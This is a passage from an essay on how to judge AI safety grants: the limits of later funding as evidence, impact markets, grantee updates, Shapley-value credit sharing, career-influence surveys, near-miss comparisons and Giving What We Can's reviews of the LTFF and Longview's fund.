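An evaluator who can't afford reviews could reasonably list every grantee from five years ago and check which ones a competent funder has supported since. That list would at least include the grantees nobody wanted to fund again.

Later funding is an unreliable measure of an earlier grant's value because the later funder is paying for future work. When Resolution launched, it wrote that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how companies train the largest models, and that all of its own research bets could fail. It also argued that the timing was right because AI systems had recently become good enough at mathematics and coding to speed up theoretical research. That reason has little to do with what a regrantor could have known in 2023. Coefficient's 2026 grant may have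 been an excellent decision, but it is a large bet on results that don't exist yet.

Leech's survey is a small example of this. After two regrantors offered him $9,000, Open Philanthropy added $5,000 because one of its staff saw the proposal in a forum post, and other donors gave $12,000. This money came before he published the new edition, so it shows that the regrants attracted attention but not whether the survey was good.

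The measure also favours organisations that want to grow. The WMDP team made the set of about 3,600 questions it had planned, and researchers use it. If the team raises no more money, a valuation based on later funding would put the grant's value at zero. Bloom took a government job, so his success would hardly count either. If Long's $7,200 grant is credited with a fifth of the $2 million that Eleos has raised, its return is 56 times, slightly better than that of the Timaeus grant. That is a poor reason to conclude that the two grants were about equally good, since the returns are similar only because Long's grant was small and the Timaeus grant was large.

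Judged by the money that followed, a grant that produced a useful negative result would rate worst of all. The Timaeus regrant paid for a test of whether a research agenda was viable. If Hoogland's team had found after six months that it wasn't, and had said so clearly, they would have saved other people years of work but probably raised no more money for the agenda.

Funders also follow fashions and watch one another. Hoogland told Richardson that because the regrant was public, other funders could see who was backing the team and why, and that he was "pretty sure" this played a significant role in winning money from SFF and others. If SFF gave partly because Hubinger had, its grant is weaker evidence that Hubinger was right to fund Timaeus. The extra money is still good for Timaeus, and Manifund reasonably counts attracting it as a benefit of publishing its grants.

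A calculation with invented numbers shows how much weaker the evidence from several funders is when they follow one another. Suppose that a careful funder supports 60% of good projects and 30% of poor ones, and that a project is equally likely to be good or poor. One funder's approval raises the chance that the project is good from 50% to 67%. If three funders each investigate and approve it independently, the chance rises to 89%. If the second and third simply follow the first, it stays at 67%.

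Real funders are somewhere in between. Coefficient has its own specialists and presumably didn't give $160 million because of a $143,000 regrant. But AI safety is a small field, and grantees often become grantmakers. Resolution now has money to regrant, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* includes Hoogland, Long, Bloom and Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk. They probably know many promising people, but people who received early grants will increasingly help decide which other early grantees get more money.

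A lack of later funding can also mislead. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. Chen remembers regrantors doing this with Timaeus and Apollo, which they all thought were obviously good. A project could easily fail to raise money for this reason.

So an evaluator who uses later funding should at least ask the later funder why it gave the money. The later funding is evidence about the first grant if the funder read the papers and thought they were excellent, but it is little or no evidence if the funder liked the new director.

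### Impact markets

The $7.6 million in Manifund's calculation is hypothetical, because nobody paid the regrantors anything when Timaeus merged. Impact markets are meant to make such gains real, so that people who spot good projects early have more money to give.

In rough outline, someone with a charitable project sells investors shares in it, called impact certificates, and uses the money to do the work. If the project goes well, a large funder later buys the certificates at a price that reflects what the project achieved, and the investors keep the profit. The investors lose their money if the project goes badly. The large funder no longer has to predict which projects will succeed, because it pays only for results.

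Scott Alexander and the prediction market company Manifold, from which Manifund grew, tried this in 2023 with forecasting projects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, and six months later five judges estimated what each was worth. One investor had paid $300 for all the shares in a university lecturer's workshops on rationality and effective altruism. The lecturer expected about 10 students and got 60. The judges valued the project at $7,500, so the investor made 25 times his money.

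That was the only project to make a profit at first. The median valuations totalled $21,125, less than two thirds of what investors had spent. The organisers then chose to pay extra for two more projects they liked, which raised the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

He was pleased that the mechanism worked at all, but the investors and judges had wanted different things. Investors spent $8,000 subsidising some prediction markets, which the judges thought added little. Nobody invested in a news site based on forecasts, but its creator built it anyway and the judges valued it at $6,000.

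One case undermined the basic idea of an impact market, which is to spare the final funder from having to make predictions. Devansh Mehta's project, which was trying to set up an impact market for journalism in India, hadn't finished when the six months were up. One judge thought it was worth $50,000 and the other four gave low figures, so he was offered the median, $1,000. The judges had disagreed about the project's future, as an ordinary grant committee might. Alexander offered to let Mehta and his main investor wait and sell later for up to $10,000 if the project succeeded. Waiting is sensible for a six-month project, but investors in AI safety might have to wait for decades.

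Manifund finished two rounds of impact certificates in 2023 and started three more. It described them as "working as intended" but not yet something that people wanted, and found that the hardest part was persuading a large funder to pay for past work. The reluctance is understandable, because paying for a finished project can't improve it. Such payments help only if investors expect them and so fund more good projects beforehand, and investors will expect them only if somebody has been making them reliably. Manifund recruited five funders, including SFF and the LTFF, to award prizes in 2025 for a later market linked to Alexander's 2024 grants.

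By 2026 interest in impact markets had faded. Someone at Manifund offered a session on their future at a conference attended by several of the idea's best-known supporters, and nobody signed up. The same post questions the need for certificates when a project can set itself up as a company and sell ordinary shares. Apollo has taken something like this route. Manifund estimates that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026, and from this derives a return of roughly 10 times on the regrants. But investors usually hope to make money, so the share price partly reflects how much customers will pay, which doesn't measure how much the work reduces risk.

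Manifund still hopes to persuade donors, now with demonstrations in "fake dollars", and the Timaeus valuation is easiest to understand as one of these. It is a clear and rather appealing illustration of how an impact market would reward an early donor. A working market would also have corrected the valuation, because a buyer would have had to decide whether the stake was worth $7.6 million.

### Reporting on every grant

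Alexander took a different approach with his main programme, ACX Grants, which funds projects ranging from deworming drugs to AI safety. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he asked everyone he had funded in late 2021 and early 2024 how their projects were going. He then went through 73 grants in order, usually quoting the grantee and then adding a comment.

About 17 of the 73 sent no update that year. Some of the requests had gone to spam folders, so a missing update didn't always mean failure. Alexander looked up many of these people himself, and wrote that he could find nothing about two of them. Six of the grants were for AI safety from the start.

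| AI safety grant | Update? | What Alexander reports |
|---|---|---|
| Help an anonymous researcher interview for a professorship | Yes | Got the post; now leads safety research at a good university |
| Help Luca De Leo start in safety research | No | Runs the AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires |
| Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalism | No | First class of seven fellows finished; no sign of the specific programme he funded |
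| Good Ancestors, AI advocacy in Australia | Yes | Testified to the Australian Senate |
| Workshop on conceptual boundaries in AI safety | Yes | Took place, with a published write-up |
| Apart Research, to train safety researchers | No | Still active, but in urgent need of money |

All six left some trace of activity, and half sent no update. With so few grants, that could easily be chance. Most of the results show only that a person got a job or an event took place. Two other grantees switched to AI safety from other work. One was a team that had been writing software for clinical trials, and the other was a candidate who lost an election and joined an AI policy think tank. A list of successes could include both, but the full list also shows that neither did what the original grant was for.

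Apart's case shows how much a valuation based on later funding depends on when it is made. In June 2025, four of Manifund's regrantors gave Apart $115,000 to keep going. Most of it came from Richard Ngo, who thought Apart had done its outreach really well. By that measure, the value of Alexander's grant would have jumped within weeks, even though what Apart had done with the money hadn't changed.

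The updates are more useful than a list of successes because they include failures. Two researchers couldn't carry out their projects and returned the money. An open-source vaccine group seems to have mostly fizzled out, and Alexander writes that he should have been able to predict this before funding it. When he had worried that a clever idea would stall at some interesting halfway point, he had almost always been right.

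He was also disappointed to find that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy startups. This fits poorly with Manifund's advice to behave like an angel investor, although one of the startups, Manifold, did extremely well. It doesn't refute the advice, because, as Alexander points out, a well-connected applicant may be more likely to succeed and also more likely to find money elsewhere. He could notice the pattern only because he had looked at the grants that disappointed him as well as the ones he was proud of.

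Alexander made his own estimate of what the two rounds, which had cost about $3 million, were worth by valuing the startup grants as investments. Companies that began with ACX Grants were worth around $50 million, and an investor at that stage typically gets about 5%, or $2.5 million. Roughly a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be startups. If the charitable four fifths did equally well, they were worth another $10 million. He warns that much of the startup value came from one company and treats the estimate as a sanity check.

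This estimate has some of the same weaknesses as the Timaeus valuation, since nobody knows whether the charities did as well as the startups. But it includes the failed startups in the cost, and the charities would have to do only a twentieth as well as the startups for the programme to break even. The more serious problem is that a company's market value may not belong in the calculation at all, because Alexander was trying to do good and any profits were a side effect.

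His judgments are still one person's view of his own programme, and they rest largely on what grantees chose to tell him. The lobbying groups impressed him most, and he thought that Good Ancestors alone might repay a substantial part of the cost of all the grants. Alongside this praise, he wondered whether lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful. He had also heard from grantmakers who feared that an apparently excellent lobbying group was doing harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

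Manifund has more AI safety grants to report on than Alexander did, and it already publishes the regrantors' reasons for making them. It could send each of its older grantees the same short request and publish the replies, along with the number who didn't answer.

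## How much of a result belongs to the grant

Alexander's grantees could tell him what they had done since he paid them, but not how much of it they would have done anyway. The problem is worse when a project has several funders, because each may truthfully say that the project would have failed without their money.

### Two funders and a spare

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Alice and Bob give $1,000 each, and the project would fail if either withdrew. Without Alice, all 15 units would be lost, so her counterfactual impact is 15 units. The same is true of Bob, so together they can claim 30 units from a project that produced 15.

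The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, avoids this double counting. It credits each donor with the average amount they add across every possible order of giving. If Alice gives first, her $1,000 achieves nothing until Bob gives his, so she adds 0 and he adds 15. If Bob gives first, the amounts are reversed, so each is credited with 7.5.

The example can also include a third donor, Carol, who would have replaced Bob if he had refused but could not have replaced Alice. Bob pays, so Carol doesn't have to.

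| Order of arrival | Alice adds | Bob adds | Carol adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Carol | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Bob, Alice, Carol | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob, Carol, Alice | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol, Alice, Bob | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol, Bob, Alice | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Alice's counterfactual impact is still 15, but Bob's has fallen from 15 to 0, because Carol would have paid if he hadn't. His Shapley value has fallen from 7.5 to 2.5. Bob gave the same amount to the same project in both versions, so an evaluator who studied only the project would not notice the difference.

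Carol's 2.5 looks odd, since she gave nothing. The Shapley value gives equal credit to people who could have done the same thing, regardless of who acted first. Sempere defends this with the example of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it independently, so neither had any counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. That seems fair when both people did the work, but it is harder to accept when one of them, like Carol, was only willing to do it.

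Bob's zero is usually too low as well, because Carol still has her $1,000. Suppose she spends it on another project worth 10 units, and that Alice and Bob had no other use for their money. The total is then 25 units. Without Bob, Carol would have funded the first project instead of the second, leaving 15. Bob's counterfactual impact is therefore 10, the value of what his grant freed Carol to fund. (The Shapley values are about 8.3 for Alice, 5.8 for Bob and 10.8 for Carol.) In AI safety, the most likely replacement for a small fund is often Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient would have paid for a project anyway, the small fund's grant still paid for a little more of whatever Coefficient funded with the money it saved.

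### Choosing grants and sharing credit

Double counting can lead funders to choose worse projects. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob could each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10 units, or they could fund a joint project worth 15. If each maximizes counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project because each can claim all 15 units, but the total is then 15 units instead of 20. If each maximizes Shapley value, they choose the separate projects because each gets credit for 10 units instead of 7.5.

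But the Shapley value is a poor guide once somebody has committed. Suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get his money back. Alice can complete it, which adds 15 units, or start her own, which adds 10. She should complete it, even though her Shapley value would be only 7.5. To decide where the next dollar should go, a funder needs a good counterfactual estimate that includes how other funders will react. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when several funders report the same success to their donors and somebody wants the claims to sum to the total.

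A funder may also claim credit for other people's money that its grant attracted. Sempere considers a charity that spends $1 million on malaria nets and draws in $400,000 from a foundation, which would otherwise have spent that money half as well. Counterfactually, the charity can claim $1.2 million worth of nets and the foundation $400,000, which together is $200,000 more than they spent. The Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000. If the foundation's alternative had been as good as nets, the charity could claim nothing for attracting the foundation's money. Likewise, the regrantors who helped Timaeus win money from SFF deserve credit for that money only to the extent that Timaeus was better than SFF's next choice.

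An evaluator must list the contributors to a result before calculating a Shapley value, and reasonable people will write different lists. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the founder of Apollo Research describes how the organisation began. A personal grant from the LTFF let him start safety research alongside his doctorate. He then joined the MATS training programme, and he says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without it. Philanthropists supplied the starting capital.

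If all three were necessary, each can claim full counterfactual credit for Apollo, and each has a Shapley value of one third. But the founder was surely necessary too, which reduces the LTFF's share to a quarter. If an evaluator also counts the funder of MATS and the mentor there who encouraged the founder, the LTFF's share falls to a sixth, even though what the LTFF did is the same in each case.

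Sempere acknowledges that Shapley values depend on how one groups the contributors. He also notes that when four parties are all necessary to save a life, saving that life costs four times as much in Shapley terms as in counterfactual terms. If only one fund switched to Shapley values, it would therefore look worse than its competitors. His online calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to estimate what each combination of contributors would have achieved, and ten contributors can be combined in about a thousand ways.

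### Asking people what influenced them

Much AI safety funding goes toward bringing people into the field. In 2020 and again in 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people why they had entered it.

The 2020 survey covered people working on, or interested in, long-term risks, including those from AI and engineered diseases. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it aimed to learn which community-building efforts had helped such people, so that Open Philanthropy could make better grants. Staff and their advisers invited 242 people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and 217 took part. Each received $200 for answering the questions, which probably took about three hours.

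Respondents first listed whatever in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do, and chose the four most important. Many answers, such as a supportive family or an open mind, had nothing to do with any funder. Respondents then rated 34 named organisations, written works and meeting places by how much each had helped or hindered them.

Before the survey, Rose and his colleagues had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. The ratings were much more even. The best of the 34 efforts got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than a tenth of the total. This fits poorly with hits-based giving, but the fixed rating scale may partly explain it, because someone who owed their whole career to one book could only give it the top mark.

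Respondents gave much of the credit to personal contact. On one measure, about 30% went to particular people they had dealt with directly, compared with 40% for organisations and 15% for books and other writing. Funders can't create these relationships directly, but they can pay for places where people meet. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a grantmaker describes a researcher who said he probably owed his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a retreat for student AI safety groups.

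The same post gives results from the 2023 survey, whose 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations. When asked for their top four influences, 60% named, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation that the grantmaker's team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 66 | 20% |
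| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Each of these people could name four influences, so this doesn't mean that 60% of them owe their careers to the funder. About 25% named university groups, which filled 82 of the 1,316 possible places, or about 6%. Both figures are correct, but a group's funder will naturally prefer to quote the 25%, which counts everyone who named an influence as full credit for it, as Alice and Bob did in counting 15 units each.

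Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories", and the 2023 survey also concentrated on people already in the field or likely to enter it. If a university group persuades five students to work on AI safety and puts off ten others, a survey like this may include the five but will almost certainly miss the ten. A group could also score well by attracting only students who had already decided to work on AI safety.

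Respondents knew that a major funder was asking, which may have brought its own programmes to mind. The funder had also learned of some of the people in the 2023 survey through the organisations it wanted to assess. It says it tries to correct for some of these effects. The results are also old, because most of the influences in the first survey date from 2015 to 2018 and most of those in the second from 2020 to 2022.

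Even a completely honest respondent may not know whether a grant made the difference. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the grantmaker a long list of influences. At 14 he read the same Harry Potter fan novel that the LTFF later bought for olympiad contestants. Later influences included a summer programme, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours, and a year of internships, which he took partly because the pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing. He nearly accepted a job at a trading firm instead. He can report all of this accurately and still be unable to tell which influences were necessary.

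The share of credit also depends on how the question is asked. In the 2020 survey, organisations got about ten percentage points more of the credit when respondents picked the three most helpful items from the list of 34 than on two other measures, and the staff weren't sure why.

### The paperclip game

People can name only the influences they remember, which matters for the forum argument over *Universal Paperclips*. The sceptic knew of nobody the game had brought into technical safety work, and pointed out that it was popular, faithful to the idea and made by a professor of game design, so most grant applicants would presumably do worse.

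Someone replied that the game was in effect marketing. Few people can name an advert that changed one of their decisions, yet companies keep paying for adverts because a very small effect on a very large audience can be worth a lot. Another participant had played the game six to twelve months before reading *Superintelligence*, the book that persuaded them to put AI risk first. They thought the game had made the book easier to understand, but if a survey asked what had influenced them, they would probably name the book rather than the game.

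A defender of the game guessed that one or two people would mention it if Open Philanthropy's survey asked about it. A survey could miss even a good result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five players entered the field because of the game, that the field has 2,000 people, and that a survey reaches 329 of them at random. The survey would miss all five about 40% of the time. Yet if such a game cost $100,000, as the LTFF's unfinished one did, each new researcher would have cost $20,000, about half the fund's average grant.

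A funder that wants to measure a diffuse effect has to plan the measurement in advance. Advertisers run a campaign in some cities and not in others, then compare sales. A funder could similarly promote a series of safety videos at a random half of a list of universities, then compare the number of applications to safety courses from each half. Nobody can now do this for a game that anyone could play online in 2017, so the dispute will probably never be settled.

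### What MATS alumni would have done

It is easy to count the MATS alumni who work in AI safety, but hard to establish how many do so because of the program. Berger quotes a figure of 80% for alumni working in the field, with no comparison group. A useful comparison group would be people who didn't take part in MATS but were as able and as keen as those who did.

MATS already has the names of applicants who only just missed a place. If a group of around 100 fellows represents 4% to 7% of applicants, about 1,400 to 2,500 people applied. Suppose 60% of the near misses now work in AI safety. MATS would then have changed about 20 careers for every 100 places, rather than 80. At 75%, it would have changed about five. A careful person with the list could look up 100 near misses in a week or two. Some will have got in on a second attempt, and the comparison should show them separately.

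Even this would not give the full effect on the field, because an alumnus may take a job that another good candidate would have had. Sempere gives the example of a post worth 100 units with three qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's counterfactual impact is 100, and that of any one applicant is 0. The Shapley values are 75 for the organisation and 8.3 for each applicant. Training one more candidate therefore adds little when jobs are scarce, but much more when candidates are scarce. Berger writes that by early 2025 a shortage of funding and talent had become the main obstacle to technical safety work. Alumni who start organisations, as Apollo's founder did, also create jobs.

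The MATS row in the 2023 survey is weak evidence either way. Only six people named the programme, but it was very small in the years that the survey mostly covers.

### Just above and just below the line

Economists who study science funding have for years estimated the effect of a grant by comparing applicants who narrowly won one with applicants who narrowly missed, a method called regression discontinuity. A review panel ranks proposals by score, and the money runs out partway down the list. The applicants just above and just below that cutoff are very similar, except that the first group got grants. If their careers later diverge, the grant is probably the reason.

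Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), used the funding cutoffs of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study applications from 1980 to 2000. A standard grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Their explanation for this small effect is that researchers who missed out usually found money elsewhere.

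*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs who fell just above and just below the funding cutoff in a Dutch grant programme. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much research money. The study found no evidence that this was because they had achieved more with their first grant. Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied for funding less often afterwards. This is a serious problem for any evaluation that treats later funding as proof of earlier merit, including the Timaeus valuation.

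Being turned down for a grant can even help some people. In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. A near miss made scientists more likely to leave the NIH system permanently, but those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners. An evaluator who looked only at the scientists who stayed would conclude that the grants had done harm.

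The LTFF's scores could support a study of this kind, partly because the managers scored most carefully near the threshold, where the comparison takes place. The evaluator would need the scores from before any discussion, since a manager who badly wants to make a grant can nudge a 2.8 up to a 2.9. The evaluator would also need the names of the rejected applicants, permission to contact them, and someone to judge everyone's later work without knowing who had been funded. Some rejected applicants will have found other funders, and the evaluator should keep them in the comparison, because their success is part of what happens when the LTFF turns applicants down.

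Because the fund's threshold changed, evaluators could also compare applications that had similar scores but fell on different sides of it. An application that averaged 2.7 would have met the threshold in the spring of 2023 but not that autumn. However, the field was changing so fast that the six-month gap might have made a difference by itself.

Small samples would limit this comparison. Suppose the evaluator found 100 people just above the funding line and 100 just below, and half of the unsuccessful group were still working in AI safety. About 64% of the successful group would have to be still working in the field before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. A difference in rare hits would be much harder to detect, because if one funded person in 50 produced a hit, the funded group would contain only about two.

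The comparison would also measure only the weakest grants the fund made. If most of the value came from applications that scored far above the threshold, donors would learn little about the fund as a whole from a finding that marginal grants did nothing. The finding would still be useful to a manager deciding whether to lower the threshold.

No outsider can do this study from the public records, which leave out the rejected applicants and nearly all of the scores. The managers could have done it, but it isn't clear whether they tried. The fund is closing, so somebody should at least keep the files.

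### When more influence may be worse

A funder may know that it changed something without knowing whether the change was good. One commenter on *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* accepts that 80,000 Hours has had tremendous influence, but says that "influence is not impact". The commenter cites a common objection that 80,000 Hours has probably done more than any other organisation to send people from effective altruism into work that makes AI more capable.

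The 2020 survey has the same ambiguity. Rose reports that, on some measures, OpenAI had at least as much positive impact on respondents as the most influential organisations and authors. This was largely because OpenAI's own employees said that working there had increased the good they did, and their answers were given extra weight because Open Philanthropy's advisers had judged their careers especially valuable. A reader who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count the same answers as evidence of harm.

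Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said the grant was partly meant to get a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help with its governance at a crucial early stage. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023), a forum discussion that summer, drew opposite views of the result.

Ryan Greenblatt, the grant's main defender there, thought it was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought its value came from the board seat rather than the money. In his view, the seat made it easier to influence OpenAI, which put more emphasis on alignment as a result, and $30 million was a low price for that. The main drawback he saw was that the grant looked like an endorsement and may have encouraged people from effective altruism to work at OpenAI, though he guessed that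 their presence had been good on balance.

Nick Laing objected that this left out the most important risk, that the grant had sped up a race to build dangerous AI. He suggested that contributing even 0.001% to the race could make the grant very harmful overall. Greenblatt replied that a race 0.001% faster would be well worth accepting for an OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the true speed-up was far larger. Laing's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but he was so unsure that a decent argument could have reversed his view.

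Greenblatt then gave an estimate that helped the other side. He thought that people with these motivations had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, although the grant was not responsible for most of them being there. If, for illustration, the grant accounts for 1% of that effect, it brought powerful AI forward by two to eleven days. Laing thought that a speed-up on Greenblatt's scale made the grant look even worse. Both men could accept the same number and still disagree about the grant, because they differ on how much a few days of preparation are worth compared with a somewhat more careful company.

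Another participant thought the grant had already succeeded, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment research. Will Aldred replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. He added that the computing power used to train models was growing by a factor of about 4.2 each year. If OpenAI's total supply grew at that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, so the promise now looks like poor evidence that the grant succeeded.

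Karnofsky accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have taken its place. He also separated OpenAI's effect from the grant's, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. The distinction is fair, but it means an evaluator would have to find out what the board seat changed, and board discussions are mostly private.

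Sempere uses a different case to show a weakness in the argument that another company would have done the same. Suppose ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the damage is done as soon as the first copy is out. Counterfactually, none of the ten did any harm, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value gives each of them a tenth of the blame. A funder that claims Shapley credit for joint successes should accept its share of joint harms on the same basis, even when someone else would have caused them anyway.

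Neither rule can determine whether the total is positive or negative, but a funder can record the disagreement before it pays. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker wanted to fund better measurements of what AI systems can do, but expected the work to bring powerful AI somewhat closer. The grantmaker first surveyed people on whether it would be harmful, and about 37% felt torn or found the question complicated. An evaluator could now ask them again.

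## Reviews of the grantmakers rather than the grants

A review of a grantmaker looks at how the funder makes decisions. The reviewer reads the staff's written case for a grant, checks whether they consulted people who knew the subject, and asks whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest. A reviewer can do this within weeks of a decision, long before the grant has any results. For example, nobody can yet settle whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did more good than harm, but someone with access to Open Philanthropy's files could find out how carefully its staff weighed the risks before approving it.

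Reviewing a grantmaker requires access to its files, though, and few funders give it. Donors who rely on such a review also have to assume that careful decisions lead to better grants. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI safety funders.

### Giving What We Can's reviews

In 2023 Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, reviewed several organisations that choose where other people's money goes. Two of them, the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), worked on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Longview Philanthropy runs the ECF for the general public and says that 2,171 people gave it $1.5 million in 2025, about $690 each. It would make no sense for each of them to investigate the fund, so a shared investigation could be very useful.

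Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that each review took about 10 researcher-days on average, many of which went to planning and correspondence.

Townsend (2023) says in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* that Longview showed him its internal guide to making grants, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers. He saw nearly the full reasoning for several of the fund's grants. For the rest, he saw only what Longview had told donors, which usually left out some of the considerations. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations. But he saw only one case in which Longview had investigated an applicant thoroughly and then not funded it. This is a serious gap, because part of a grantmaker's skill is deciding which applicants to turn down.

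Townsend started from a long list of questions about a fund's goals, methods, expertise, incentives and honesty with the public. A few were about results, such as how past grantees had performed and whether the fund checked their performance. Giving What We Can originally planned to ask whether a fund reliably picked the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no fund could claim to do that, so Giving What We Can asked instead whether donors had a clearly better option. A fund can meet this standard because it is good or because donors have few alternatives.

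The ECF grant that Townsend describes in most detail came to Longview from another funder. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best qualified people, and made some of the money depend on how the first year went. Townsend found no significant gaps in the reasoning. But he had no direct experience in the grant's technical field, so he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises, and he would probably have missed a false premise in an otherwise well-argued case.

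### How much past results counted

Townsend reviewed one grant that Longview had made several years earlier, outside the ECF. Longview had forecast some key figures for the grantee and later written two follow-up documents, but had not fully checked the forecasts. Townsend compared the forecasts with public information and reports that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected. This is a good sign, but it comes from only one grant.

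Longview told Townsend that forecasts are an optional part of its investigations and that it now checks their accuracy only when it renews a grant. Its record of forecast accuracy may therefore leave out grants it did not renew.

Townsend had reasonable grounds for not judging the ECF by its own grants alone. The fund was only about a year old, and other donors would have paid for many of its projects anyway. A donation to the ECF may mainly free up money for Longview's other grants. He therefore looked at Longview's grantmaking as a whole and at how well it coordinated with other funders. He saw plenty of indirect evidence of coordination but did not check any detailed examples.

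Results seem to have counted for even less in Giving What We Can's review of the LTFF. Giving What We Can found that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to use more money. It criticised the fund's slow replies and the quantity, diversity and quality of its recorded reasoning, and blamed both mainly on the growth in applications. Its summary includes no finding about what the grants had produced. A commenter on the announcement of the verdict pointed out that there were essentially no follow-up evaluations of the fund's grants.

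### Better procedures, same recommendation

Giving What We Can recommended both funds and decided to split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. Townsend thought the LTFF's procedures had more room for improvement than Longview's, but he did not think this meant that Longview made more cost-effective grants. So even after reviewing both funds, he could not tell a donor which one would do more good with another dollar.

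Before the review, he had suspected that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might be more cost-effective than a typical ECF grant, but after looking at both funds he no longer thought so.

Giving What We Can had conflicts of interest as a reviewer. It had started the ECF in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's public reports until partway through the review. It also belonged to the same legal entity as both Longview and EA Funds. Townsend discloses his organisation's role in the ECF at the start of his report. He also criticises the ECF's public reports for leaving out the case against each grant, and says this was largely Giving What We Can's fault.

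The reviews were also more than a formality. In the same round, Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, a well-known organisation in its field. A similar decision against a fund working on catastrophic risks would be more reassuring, but Giving What We Can reviewed only two such funds and recommended both.

A review like this is good at finding inconsistency. Townsend noticed that Longview made forecasts for some grants but not for others, and that in at least one case it had hardly discussed how large the grant should be. A review can also show whether staff disclosed their conflicts of interest and answered the main objections to a grant. In one older file, Townsend found nothing negative about anyone's track record.

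But the reviewer can judge only what the staff wrote down. Giving What We Can acknowledged this in a later dispute with Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors, over a review of its global health fund. A grant might be good enough even if the write-up failed to show it, because the researcher may have known things they didn't record. A fund that documents its reasoning well will therefore look better than one that reasons well but documents it poorly. The grant files also cannot show that a grant worked, however well they are written.

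### The 2026 statement

Both funds are now closing. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the organisation can't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF to judge the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different scope. This agrees with the LTFF managers' reason for retiring the fund's name. A study of which LTFF grants had worked would have stayed useful for longer, because the new managers could have used it when choosing grants.

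Giving What We Can wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026 and approached eight candidates, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was "available and ready". Giving What We Can doesn't say why the other seven weren't. Some may have been too new to have much of a track record, since EA Funds has agreed to a review of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have one.

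Until then, there is no AI safety fund that Giving What We Can has evaluated and recommends. Gifts made to the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 will still go to the two old funds for their last rounds. Some of the money given later may go to the nuclear fund, and the rest will be held until the 2027 evaluations. If none of the candidates is good enough, Giving What We Can expects its research team to choose grants itself, with expert advice.

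Giving What We Can's donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, cites as a positive signal that the LTFF's managers handed over money they could have used for their own grants. The managers know the work well, so this carries some weight, though they kept control of about three times as much.

### The case for written scoring criteria

Jason Green-Lowe published a harsher criticism of AI safety funders' procedures in June 2025. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that stopped work for lack of money after these funders turned it down. He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders before publication and says none of their corrections affected his main point.

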